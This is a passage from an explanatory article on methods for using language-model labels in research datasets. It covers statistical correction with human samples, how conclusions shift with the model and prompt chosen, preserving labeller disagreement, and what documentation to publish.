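In the example, π is 400/10,000 = 0.04, so each human label stands for 25 posts. In the simplest version, g is the machine's own label, so a post that nobody checked keeps its 0 or 1. A false alarm in the sample gets 1 + 25 × (0 − 1) = −24, and a missed toxic post gets 0 + 25 × (1 − 0) = 25. The average over all posts is (3,000 − 25 × 44 + 25 × 12) / 10,000 = 0.22, the same as before.

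The values are right on average, so a researcher can use them to compare newcomers with regulars, even though a toxicity of −24 makes no sense as a label for one post. In the full method, g comes from a second model that learns to predict the human labels from the machine labels and other information. The researcher trains this model on one part of the sample and applies it to another, so that no post's human label influences its own prediction.

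The sampling probability can differ between posts, as long as the researcher knows it and it is never zero. This lets the researcher sample a small group more heavily. For example, people could label 200 of the 1,500 posts in a dialect, each standing for 7.5 posts, and 200 of the other 8,500, each standing for 42.5.

Egami and colleagues tested the correction method on a toxicity dataset of 500 texts. Flan-UL2, an older model, labelled only 56.6% of the texts correctly, and its uncorrected estimate of the share of toxic texts was off by 34.8 percentage points. Correcting the estimate with 100 expert labels removed the bias. But the typical error was then 4.9 points, compared with 5.0 from the expert labels alone, so the machine labels contributed almost nothing. On misinformation, where Flan-UL2 labelled 77.6% of texts correctly, adding its labels reduced the typical error from 5.0 to 4.3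 points.

Labels need correcting even when the model is accurate. In a simulation with labels that were 90% accurate, the uncorrected 95% intervals contained the true value only 40% of the time. The correction method requires trustworthy human labels and a corpus that is complete at the start. If a dataset maker later adds posts from another forum, people have to label a new sample.

### Conclusions that change with the model and the prompt

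A researcher has to choose a model and a prompt, and another reasonable choice might lead to a different conclusion. Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how often this happens. Their term "LLM hacking" covers both honest mistakes and deliberate manipulation. They repeated 37 labelling tasks from published social science studies with 18 models and several prompts, producing 13 million labels. They then used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses and checked whether the conclusions matched those from human labels.

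The best models led to a wrong conclusion for about 31% of the hypotheses, and the smallest for about half. Most of these errors were failures to detect a real effect. But a dishonest researcher could usually have produced a false result by choosing a particular model and prompt. For 94.4% of the hypotheses with no real effect, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a statistically significant effect. For 68.3% of those with a real effect, at least one combination reversed its direction. A historian who asked whether pamphlets became more abusive after 1640 might find a rise with one prompt and a fall with another.

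The 31% figure is less serious than it sounds. Errors were most common for results close to the threshold of statistical significance, where almost any change in the data can change the conclusion. Even 1,000 human labels, used alone, led to wrong conclusions about 20% of the time. The models are also more than a year old. Better models made fewer mistakes, but the choice of task mattered more than the model's accuracy. Prompt wording accounted for less than 1% of the explained variation in risk. A new prompt can therefore change a result, but no style of prompt was reliably safer.

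False positives and missed effects need different remedies. False positives occurred about 10% of the time when the researchers used just 100 human labels and no machine labels, and 30% to 40% of the time when they mixed human and machine labels without a correction. Corrections such as design-based supervised learning reduced false positives to the expected level but raised the rate of missed effects by up to 60 percentage points. Much of that increase is probably due to wider, more accurate margins of error, because uncorrected machine labels make small effects look more certain than they are.

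Baumann and colleagues recommend that researchers register their choice of model and prompt before seeing any results, and report every combination they tried. This takes little effort and would make deliberate manipulation much harder to hide.

### Keeping disagreement in the labels

Majority votes discard disagreement among labellers, and some of it is lost earlier, when labellers who think both answers are reasonable have to choose one. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) separates real differences of opinion from inattention and from the effect of this forced choice.

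Forcing people to choose between "toxic" and "not toxic" can change the majority label even when nobody's opinion of the post changes. Suppose 40% of a forum's members think a post is toxic, 30% think it isn't, and 30% could accept either label. If the undecided members split evenly, 55% will answer "toxic". If nine in ten of them give the author the benefit of the doubt, only 43% will.

Guerdan and colleagues propose letting people select every answer they find reasonable, or adding a "maybe" option. They tested five commercial models as judges of toxicity on Civil Comments, a dataset of online comments. The usual validation method picked a judge that performed 34% worse than the one they picked when they allowed for several reasonable answers. They also warn that prediction-powered inference has the same problem, because it treats the human labels as correct.

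If the dataset stores the count of each answer, such as three "toxic", one "maybe" and one "not toxic", each user can choose a cut-off for calling a text toxic. Guerdan and colleagues regard the cut-off as a policy decision, so it shouldn't be hidden in the labels.

Machine labels can take the same form, as an estimate of the share of members who would object. A dataset maker can score these estimates by their average gap from the actual share or by the percentage of posts they place on the correct side of a cut-off, and the two scores can give opposite results. If 45% of members object to a post and the machine estimates 55%, the estimate is close but falls on the wrong side of a 50% cut-off. If 55% object and the machine estimates 100%, the estimate is on the correct side but far off. A moderator would care more about the first error and a historian of public opinion about the second, so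 the dataset maker should report both scores.

Making the labels more consistent does not improve them for this purpose. Omar and colleagues offer a stricter version of their test that a model also fails if it raises agreement too much, since the labels would then obscure real differences between people.

### What to publish with the dataset

Calderon and colleagues ask researchers to publish the human labels and describe the labellers' expertise, training and instructions. Berezin and colleagues also ask for the evidence behind each judgement and an explanation of how the dataset maker combined different audiences. These requests and the methods above suggest the following list.

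| What to publish | Why others need it |
|---|---|
| The audience, place and dates that the labels represent | To decide whether the labels suit their purpose |
| Each person's answers, with the instructions | To measure agreement and try other cut-offs or audience weights |
| Whether each label came from a person or a machine | To keep machine labels out of tests |
| The probability of choosing each post for human labelling | To correct totals and comparisons |
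| The model version, the prompt and every alternative tried | To see whether the conclusions depend on them |
| Error rates for each group, with margins | To see whose speech the machine misjudges |
| Results on the five slices | To see whether the labels respond to context |
| The date of the last human check | To know when the labels may be out of date |

In a small community, individual answers could reveal who wrote them, even without names. The dataset maker may then have to publish only the totals for each post, or share the full answers only with researchers who agree to protect them.

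If a dataset maker publishes every human label, future models may also train on those labels and then do well on the test from memory. Underwood and colleagues put only a sample of their historical questions online for this reason. A dataset maker could likewise hold back a few hundred human-labelled posts to test new models.
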